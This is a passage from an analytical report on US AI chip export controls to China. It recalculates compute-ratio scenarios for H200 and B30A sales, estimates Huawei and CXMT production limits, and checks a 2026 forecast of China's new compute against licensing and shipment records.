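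The exception is chips that Nvidia had already made. It reportedly held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, and few customers outside China seemed to want them at current prices. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. The institute found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would leave American buyers with fewer chips. The first several hundred thousand H200s therefore fit the elastic version of the model, while newly made ones fit the inelastic version.

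For newly made H200s, even the inelastic formula is too favourable to the United States. It assumes that American and partner buyers together lose exactly as much compute as China gains. That is about right for the B30A, which has half the memory stacks of a B300 and half the performance. An H200, however, uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200, an earlier Blackwell, uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory is the bottleneck, each H200 costs three-quarters of a B200:

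$$\frac{0.75 \times 4{,}500}{1{,}979} \approx 1.7$$

The numbers are in trillions of dense FP8 operations per second. Other customers lose 1.7 units of compute for every unit that China gains. This is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't increase production.

### What happens if China makes twice as many chips

The 167,000 figure for Chinese output is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, multiplied by 1.5 to account for smaller Chinese designers. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 62,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, which alone would give a Chinese total of 93,000. Bloomberg expected 160,000, which would give 240,000. The table shows four of the scenarios recalculated with these totals and with double the institute's figure, all assuming inelastic supply.

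| Chinese output, B300-equivalents | No exports or smuggling | 4% smuggled | 26% of Nvidia's output | 45% of U.S. output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93,000 | 56 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| 167,000 | 31 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 0.87 |
| 240,000 | 22 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| 334,000 | 15 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 0.83 |

Doubling Chinese output halves the ratio without exports, but in the scenario with the largest sales the ratio only moves from 0.87 to 0.83. When China buys millions of American chips, *C* is small compared with *sT*, and the formula comes close to

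$$r \approx \frac{0.75\,(1-s)}{s}$$

This does not depend on either country's output. When *s* is 0.45, it gives 0.92, which is close to the full result. A forecaster with an accurate estimate of Chinese purchases could estimate the effect of very large sales without knowing anything about Huawei's factories.

The ratio under strict controls, the most favourable result for the institute's preferred policy, is much less certain because it depends directly on the number of Chinese-made chips, the figure analysts know least about. Epoch AI estimates about 140,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei alone in 2025, so 167,000 for all Chinese companies in 2026 allows for little growth.

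In March 2026, however, the Institute for Progress seems to have used a lower figure for Chinese output. It wrote that exports of up to a million H200s would give Chinese labs about four times more compute than China could make that year. A million H200s are about 264,000 B300-equivalents, only 1.6 times the October figure for Chinese output. The March comparison implies that China would make between 66,000 and 88,000 B300-equivalents, so the ratio without exports would be about 60 to 80. This apparent change in assumptions raised the ratio by a factor of two or more within five months.

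### The H200 and the cost of older chips

The December 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues applies the same nine scenarios to the H200, with changes because it is an older chip. Chinese companies spend as much as they would have spent on B30As but get only 70% as much compute. China also keeps smuggling Blackwells, because it can't buy them legally.

The 70% comes from comparing whole clusters with the same FP8 speed. Khan and colleagues use rental prices to compare the cost of servers and assume that networking costs rise with the number of chips. From their inputs, matching a B300 cluster with H200s means spending 1.23 times as much on servers, 2.25 times as much on networking and 1.52 times as much on energy. Servers make up 71% of the cost of the B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%:

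$$0.71 \times 1.23 + 0.19 \times 2.25 + 0.10 \times 1.52 \approx 1.45$$

The H200 cluster therefore costs about 50% more, so the same money buys about 70% as much compute. The extra cost for the B30A was only about 20%.

The 70% figure is more accurate for training than for inference. The H200 has about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, so Chinese buyers would lose little by using it for many inference tasks. For the inference tasks that suit Blackwells best, Khan and colleagues estimate that Blackwells have up to a fivefold advantage.

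Subsidies could make up some of the difference. In the B30A scenarios, the institute assumed that the Chinese government and American exporters would cover the whole 20%, noting that China had spent $45 billion on electric vehicle subsidies in 2023. For the H200, Khan and colleagues capped the subsidy at $15 billion in every scenario because they expected Beijing to pay less for an older chip. That wasn't enough to close the cost gap in any scenario. The cap is a guess about Chinese politics, and a larger subsidy would bring the results closer to those for the B30A.

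### Why the lead is either 21-fold or 49-fold

Khan and colleagues give two figures for the U.S. lead without exports or smuggling. Both follow from the figure of 31 in the October paper, which compared chips by total processing performance (TPP).

The institute's TPP of 60,000 for the B300 is based on the chip's FP4 speed. In FP8, the B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 40,000. Huawei's chips don't compute in four bits, so their TPP stays the same. The ratio therefore falls from 31 to about 21 in FP8 (31 × 40,000 ÷ 60,000).

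A B300 can do three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8. Khan and colleagues apply this gain to 70% of American output, which includes all of Nvidia's 63% and about half of Google's 13%. They count only half of Google's share because its chips have a 4-bit format that is useful for inference but not for training. The average gain is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3, or 2.4, which raises the ratio from 21 to 49 if American companies can make full use of FP4.

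The better figure depends on how the labs use their chips. Khan and colleagues expected companies to make partial use of FP4 in 2026, which would put the effective ratio between the two figures.

### Three different ranges for unrestricted H200 sales

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far unrestricted sales would reduce the American lead. In its summary, the ratio falls to between 6.7 and 1.2. The body gives a range of 4.0 to 1.3 if American companies use FP4 at scale, but the next sentence gives 6.7 to 2.1 under the same condition. Both an earlier and a later version of the paper contain this mismatch.

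Redoing the calculation shows that the range of 4.0 to 1.3 belongs to FP8. In the conservative scenario, with elastic supply and compute measured in B300s running FP8, China has:

- 0.79 million from H200 purchases, which is 70% of the 1.13 million in the B30A scenario
- 0.28 million from smuggled Blackwells
- 0.25 million from its own production

China's total is 1.32 million, compared with 5.17 million for the United States, a ratio of 3.9. If companies use FP4, the U.S. total rises to 12.4 million. China's rises to only 1.87 million, because only its smuggled Blackwells benefit, and the ratio becomes 6.6. These ratios are close to the published 4.0 and 6.7, even though this version leaves out the subsidy.

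The most aggressive scenario gives 1.24 in FP8, so the summary seems to combine the best U.S. result in FP4 with the worst in FP8. The calculation isn't precise enough to show whether the lower end should be 1.2 or 1.3, but the difference matters little.

The range changed again in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Phillips-Robins, 2025), which gives it as 1.2 to 5 and applies it to installed compute. Khan and colleagues estimated the ratio for chips produced in 2026, and that ratio would change faster than the one for installed compute.

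### How the scenarios compare with the rule

Even the conservative case, the smallest sales scenario, involves more chips than Washington went on to allow. Its 0.79 million B300-equivalents amount to about 2 million H200s, which is close to reported demand. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. But the institute put the cap in the January 2026 regulation at between 817,000 and one million chips, including a small number from AMD. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, gives a similar estimate of about 890,000.

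By the method above, selling China a million H200s from existing stock would lower the FP8 ratio from about 10, with smuggling alone, to a little under 6. This is a large drop, but the United States would still have a clear lead. Phillips-Robins likewise argues that how many chips China can buy matters much more than which ones.

He also notes that if legal sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. Khan and colleagues' scenarios ignore this and add H200 sales on top of smuggling, so they probably overstate the effect of small sales.

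### The case for selling

Supporters of exports argue that sales bring in revenue, keep China dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. President Trump emphasised the money when he announced the H200 decision. He promised a 25% payment to the United States and said the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers", according to the announcement reprinted in the blog post *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, a million H200s would bring in $27 billion, of which the government would get nearly $7 billion.

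Most of this revenue is new if Nvidia sells H200s that it has already made and can't sell elsewhere. If it has to cut Blackwell production to make them, it loses sales to other customers, and Khan and colleagues think it probably earns a higher margin on Blackwells. Nvidia might still gain overall by raising prices, since TechInsights expects competition between Chinese and existing customers to let it pass on the 25% charge.

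In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had also claimed that China was "right behind us" in AI chips, which would make a ban look pointless. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was improving but found that it still faced major bottlenecks.

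Some Chinese commentators also thought the United States wanted China to depend on American chips. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reports that Hu Xijin, a well-known media figure, called the H200 decision a "strategy in plain sight" to keep Chinese companies using them. Khan and colleagues argue that China will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy H200s, because its leaders already see reliance on American chips as a weakness. They add that developers can move models between different makers' chips with only a modest loss of efficiency. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. This weakens the claim that sales would lock China in, although Chinese developers' trouble with Huawei's software suggests that switching isn't always easy.

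### Whether sales would take customers from Huawei

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the argument about Huawei most directly. He opposed selling China the newest chips but said the government should consider selling a "less current chip" if doing so could "take share away from Huawei", according to The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*. He feared that Huawei would use its sales in China to "scale up to compete with the U.S. globally", according to Wccftech.

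The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei's problem is a lack of chips to sell. Export controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can produce, and Chinese demand far exceeds that number. Huawei can sell everything it makes even if Nvidia is in the market, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. The institute also expects Beijing to guarantee customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

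If the goal is to hold Huawei back, the institute would rather restrict its production directly. It recommends minimising exports of powerful AI chips, doing more to stop high-bandwidth memory from reaching Huawei, and barring all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Barring those sales would need help from allies, since a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines. Phillips-Robins warns that the Netherlands may see little reason to accept tighter controls while Washington allows sales of advanced chips to China.

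In 2026, any sales Huawei lost could have offset only a small part of China's gain in chips. Even if B30As had displaced every Chinese AI chip in the conservative scenario with elastic supply, China would have gained 1.13 million B300-equivalents and lost 167,000, and the ratio would have risen only from 4.0 to 4.6. Sacks' argument has to be about later years, when lower revenue and fewer demanding customers might slow Huawei's progress, and a forecast for a single year can't test that.

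Khan and colleagues discuss one way a ban might help Huawei in the long run. Without American chips, the Chinese government might direct Huawei's output to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve its software faster than government offices would. They counter that the government has already pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run, and that better software is of little use if Huawei can't make enough chips.

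This reply, like the main argument, depends on the evidence that factory capacity limits Huawei's sales. That evidence looks convincing for 2026. If Chinese production grew enough that Huawei had to compete for buyers, Nvidia's sales could start to take customers from Huawei, and Sacks' argument would become much stronger.

Nvidia sold China too few H200s for the outcome to settle the question. Days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). In July 2026, a U.S. official said only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing's reluctance supports the institute's view that China would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington allowed. But the institute had also expected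 Chinese restrictions on American chips to be brief or to narrow, and its sales scenarios assumed Chinese companies would be free to buy them.

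## How many AI chips China can make itself

An AI chip combines parts from several factories, so the scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), forecast that Huawei would finish about 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. It estimated that China's factories could make enough processors for more than 5 million of these chips, but Huawei lacked the memory to finish that many.

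### From lithography machine to finished chip

Chip production starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines. To print finer features, it exposes the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many.

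SMIC then cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and by a rough calculation a wafer holds about 80 of them. Many don't work. If defects fall at random with density *d*, the share of dies of area *A* that escape them, called the yield, is

$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

so large dies fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. The same density of defects would leave only about 18% of 910C dies working. That fits the yields of 5% to 20% that the Institute for Progress cites for Ascends, and it also fits the vaguer figure of under 50% that Blablová and Rahman give for SMIC, since yields depend so much on the size of the die.

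The formula may also explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower rated speed than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took the drop as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. The 950's dies measure only about 400 square millimetres. At the same defect density, 35% of them would work and a wafer would hold about 140, so SMIC would get around 50 good dies per wafer instead of 14. A 950 has two-thirds of the 910C's rated speed, but each wafer would still yield more than twice as much compute. The two explanations are compatible, because a chipmaker with better yields would have had less reason to shrink the die.

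The processor dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. China's main producer is CXMT. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a shared base and wires them together. Chinese firms have decades of experience with packaging, but a failure at this step can waste every part in the package.

For the 910C, which takes two dies and eight memory stacks, the whole chain comes down to

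$$\text{finished chips} = p \times \min\left(\frac{\text{working dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{memory stacks}}{8}\right)$$

where *p* is the packaging yield. More of the plentiful part adds nothing.

Patel and colleagues' figures for SMIC show how unequal the two supplies were. They put its capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At a 12.5% yield, the middle of the range above, each wafer gives about 10 working dies. Dies for 275,000 910Cs would take 55,000 wafers, about 8% of the year's capacity.

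Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei in breach of export controls. They expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. As of October 2025, every Ascend chip that outside analysts had taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the Institute for Progress thought China might not yet have made the chips in volume. Forecasts of Chinese output were based on estimates of how much the factories could make.

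### Two versions of the memory calculation

The 275,000 comes from the Institute for Progress, which cites SemiAnalysis' projection that CXMT would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026:

$$\frac{2.2\text{ million}}{8} = 275{,}000$$

Patel and colleagues' version is nearly the same, with about 2 million stacks and 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The calculation overstates the total by assuming that packaging never fails. At a packaging yield of 70%, the total would drop to about 190,000. The calculation also counts only Chinese memory, which understates the total.

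China had a lot of foreign memory as well. In December 2024, Washington announced controls on HBM that took full effect only at the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the gap, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks. Epoch AI's assumptions make it possible to work out roughly how many stacks Chinese chipmakers could draw on in 2026:

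- Huawei got 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million. Its production through 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging, which leaves 2.8 million.
- Smuggling in 2025 saved about 1.5 million more of the stockpile for use in 2026.
- Smuggling in 2026 added about 0.4 million.
- CXMT's projected output was 2.2 million.

That comes to 6.9 million, or about 7 million stacks. With a packaging yield of 70%, China could finish

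$$\frac{0.7 \times 6.9\text{ million}}{8} \approx 600{,}000$$

The number of 910Cs is more than twice that in the first version. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, it would be about 690,000.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this sum. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, using an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggled stacks, the total would still be 5 million, so the stockpile accounts for most of the difference between the two calculations. Because China can use the stockpile only once, the first calculation is a better guide to what China can keep making, and the second to what it could make in 2026.

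### What analysts expected from Huawei

The Institute for Progress collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The lowest is based on the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips, and the highest on SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 800,000.

The two forecasts behind the institute's figure for 2026 disagreed about whether output would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis forecast 62,000, a fall of more than half, as the foreign memory ran out. Bloomberg forecast 160,000, up about two-thirds from its 2025 figure of 95,000, which was lower than SemiAnalysis' figure for that year. A forecaster who thought Huawei had made very little in 2025 had less reason to expect a collapse, because Huawei would have used up less of its stockpile.

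McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia using two sets of assumptions. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles all three figures. Over the same years, Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and about 10 million chips, and moves to faster ones. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei produces 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

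McGuire, Patel and colleagues, and the Institute for Progress all want strict export controls, so they might have reasons to stress Huawei's weakness. This probably matters little in McGuire's case, because he deliberately set the aggressive numbers above most published estimates.

### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on the company's plans. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

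| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or saved by smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's. That share and the 1.5 million chips both fall between McGuire's two cases.

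Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output comes to about 230,000 B300-equivalents. That is over 40% above the higher of the two forecasts for 2026, and more than the 167,000 that the Institute for Progress assumed for all Chinese companies. Chinese HBM, however, went into chips equivalent to only about 32,000 B300s, well below the 55,000 that the institute had calculated from CXMT's projected output. Huawei beat the forecasts because it had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis expected and because it designed a chip that didn't need HBM.

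Patel and colleagues had considered the second option, slower memory, and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei got around part of the problem by dividing the work between chips. When a model answers a request, it first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that needs mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends on memory bandwidth. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, half the 910C's, so Huawei sells it for prefill and saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

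A 950PR and a 950DT count the same in H100-equivalents, which overstates the performance of a fleet made up mostly of 950PRs. Chips can also perform below their rating. The 910C is rated at 76% of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60%, as McGuire notes.

These figures are all modelled estimates for a year that hasn't ended, and the one for Chinese HBM is especially sensitive to assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats published figures for CXMT's capacity as levels reached at the end of each year and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

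### Memory output at CXMT

CXMT has plenty of capacity to make memory in general. Citrini Research forecasts that it will end 2026 able to make about 350,000 wafers a month, only 25,000 fewer than Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. SemiAnalysis expects about 30,000 of those wafers to go to HBM by the end of the year, up from 5,000 a year earlier, which would leave more than nine-tenths of CXMT's capacity for ordinary memory.

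Moving capacity to HBM requires extra equipment to drill vertical connections through the dies and stack them, and CXMT has had trouble with the process. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. The company has since started making small quantities of HBM3E, the next version, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

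*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CXMT was preparing to begin HBM3E production with yields of only 20% to 30%. *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites Reuters and puts the yield at little more than 20%. In a normal market, a company would probably wait for better yields, so CXMT's decision suggests that its customers will buy whatever HBM they can get.

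Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs gives a rough idea of how much HBM China made. Each chip uses four stacks, so Huawei's finished chips contain just under a million stacks. CXMT made about 1.4 million stacks in time for chips finished in 2026, if packaging wastes a fifth of the stacks and Huawei gets everything from XMC, a smaller producer, and 75% of CXMT's output, as Epoch AI assumes. SemiAnalysis had projected 2.2 million for the year.

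### DeepSeek's Ascends and the Horinger site

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the system already handled substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the model produced about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second for each request, and half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but this is still good evidence that Chinese companies can use Ascends to serve a modern model to many users.

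*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the chips were 950DTs, the version that needs HBM. It reports that each chip handled 929,600 input tokens per second, but 97.2% of that input came from a cache of text the system had already processed. Excluding cached input, each chip handled about 26,000 tokens per second. The test also didn't involve training, which Huawei's chips have had more trouble with.

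DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Those 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

By coincidence, this is also the estimated size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the same region. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images by measuring the cooling units on each building, since a building can't run more chips than it can cool. They left out one zone with too few units for AI servers. Water vapour over the cooling towers and coloured ghosts around moving fans suggested which buildings were running.

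Three buildings at Huawei's Horinger site were operating by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% range for the site's total compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute as their central estimate for the site, and more than Huawei's entire chip output for 2026.

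Horinger is only a partial check on the production estimates. It shows that Huawei has built and powered large sites, and the chips there would be about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is a plausible share. But Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to decide which chips the buildings contained, and satellite images don't show what is inside the racks. An error in those sales estimates could therefore make the estimate for Horinger wrong too.

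### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of export controls argue that cutting China off from Nvidia pushes it to build its own chip industry. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), Chinese technology companies realised that they could lose access to a chip or an operating system overnight when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. Seven years later, the article says, AI developers are helping to build the Chinese alternative as well as buying it.

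The best evidence for this objection comes from software. Khan and colleagues noted that a ban might help Huawei, because expert developers who have to use its chips also improve its software, which makes the chips more useful and attracts more work. Epoch AI describes this as a possible flywheel but considers it at an early stage, with Huawei's software still years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026) tested the 950PR themselves, and in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* they say Huawei's software and tools are already mature. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy the compute it needs elsewhere.

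Investment in Chinese chipmaking has also grown since the export controls. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. In August 2025, a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

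The Institute for Progress replies, as it does to Sacks' argument about Huawei's market, that restrictions on equipment limit Chinese output, rather than demand. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. In September, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). In 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as one would expect if memory was the bottleneck.

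After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, demand for Huawei's Ascend chips jumped and Huawei made far more of them. But much of that growth came from TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei already had, so it gives critics little evidence that the restriction made Chinese factories more productive.

The reply is weaker over longer periods. Companies with guaranteed customers can afford to buy tools, accept very low yields and design around a shortage, as Huawei did with the 950PR. The equipment controls also have gaps. As of late 2025, ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and Japanese suppliers sold CXMT tools for making HBM. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own machines, although this may take a long time. The Institute for Progress points out that ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, but TSMC did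 not start making 7-nanometre chips until 2018, using much more advanced immersion machines.

Several observations could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Unsold chips.** If Huawei started cutting prices or building up stock while its factories had spare capacity, demand would be the limit. Its cloud division has begun to offer computing on Ascend 950s overseas, according to TechNode, but a rental service might use very few chips.
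- **A large change in Nvidia's sales.** If Beijing let in several hundred thousand H200s and Huawei kept making and selling as many Ascends as before, the critics' argument would look weak. If Huawei or CXMT then cancelled expansion plans, it would look much stronger.
- **The source of CXMT's growth.** CXMT's yields might rise quickly on equipment it already has, or on Chinese replacements. That would suggest that money and practice can overcome the controls. If its HBM output grew only after new deliveries of foreign tools, equipment would be the real ceiling.
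- **What developers do when they have a choice.** Chinese labs still take Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI. If DeepSeek kept moving work to Ascends even with plenty of H200s on offer, the controls might already have created a competitor that later sales couldn't remove.

The second test would be the most informative because it changes demand without changing the factories' equipment. Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 were too small to serve as that test.

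## A forecast of China's new compute in 2026, checked against the year

Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of new compute that year. He expected most of it to be H200s that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia. The total now looks roughly right, but his breakdown by source was far off. Beijing let in few H200s, while Huawei made nearly three times as much compute as he had expected.

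### Where the 320,000 would come from

Grunewald added up four sources: licensed imports, chips made in China, Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally for proxies, and smuggled chips. He gave a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000 for the total. He left out chips that Chinese companies rent, because those companies don't own them.

| Source | Share | B300-equivalents | Approximate number of chips |
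|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 192,000 | 730,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 400,000, if all were 910Cs |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 15% | 48,000 | depends on the mix |

The last two columns are calculated from his total and shares, using the Institute for Progress' conversion by total processing performance (TPP). One version of the forecast also gives 40,000 for Huawei's domestic output, but that would be an eighth of the total. The 25% share, which gives 80,000, fits the rest of the breakdown, so 80,000 is the figure to check.

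Grunewald thought 320,000 B300-equivalents would be enough to train about six models at once on the scale of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. His forecast was still cautious compared with others in the debate over H200 sales. Even in the smallest sales scenario from Khan and colleagues, China bought four times as much H200 compute as he expected. If U.S. buyers got the 5.17 million B300-equivalents that the institute had forecast, they would add about 16 times as much compute as China under his central estimate, and about 9 to 34 times as much across his interval.

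### What Washington licensed

In November 2026, Congress published the Commerce Department's records of licence applications for AI chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The department granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and their entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

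The approved number is very close to what IAPS and the Institute for Progress expected the January regulation to allow. It is also somewhat higher than the 730,000 H200s that Grunewald's forecast implied, so he didn't overestimate how many the U.S. government would approve for sale.

The department treated customers very differently. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which recounts a Bloomberg report, gives figures for four of them:

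- Tencent got permission for 150,000 chips, everything it had requested.
- Alibaba got 75,000 of the 950,000 it had requested, or 8%.
- Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they had requested, which comes to 47,000 chips between them.

These four account for 272,000 of the approved chips. The department kept issuing licences, and by July it had cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

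The 3.4 million chips requested are probably more than Chinese companies would have bought. At the reported $27,000 per H200, they would cost about $92 billion, roughly twice TechInsights' estimate of unconstrained Chinese demand. Applicants had little reason to request fewer chips than they might want. Even half the requested number would be about twice what the department approved.

The committee objected that some of the approved buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on it since January 2025. But according to ServerNews, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD weren't on it when the department approved their licences, because the Pentagon listed them in February 2026, withdrew that list and didn't name them again until June.

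### How many H200s China bought and received

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to receive H200s, but none had received any. The "very small quantity" that a U.S. official described in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin.

The first sizeable deliveries came soon after. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and that a few other technology companies were expecting similar shipments. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If "several" means three to six, the mainland had received between 30,000 and 60,000 H200s.

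Nvidia's revenue implies a somewhat higher number. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or fewer if the revenue includes other server parts. In the previous quarter, the share was about 1%, or roughly $0.9 billion, which adds 33,000 chips. Together, the two quarters come to about 120,000 H200s, equivalent to about 32,000 B300s, or one-sixth of what Grunewald expected.

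Nvidia's outlook for the October quarter had assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, so even these sales were more than it had planned for. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its next forecast too.

About 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, five times Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China in those two quarters, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them. China can't train or run models on chips in a warehouse, and Chinese companies apparently didn't own most of these. Counting every H200 that reached Hong Kong as Chinese would give over four-fifths of the number Grunewald forecast.

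### Whether Washington or Beijing limited sales

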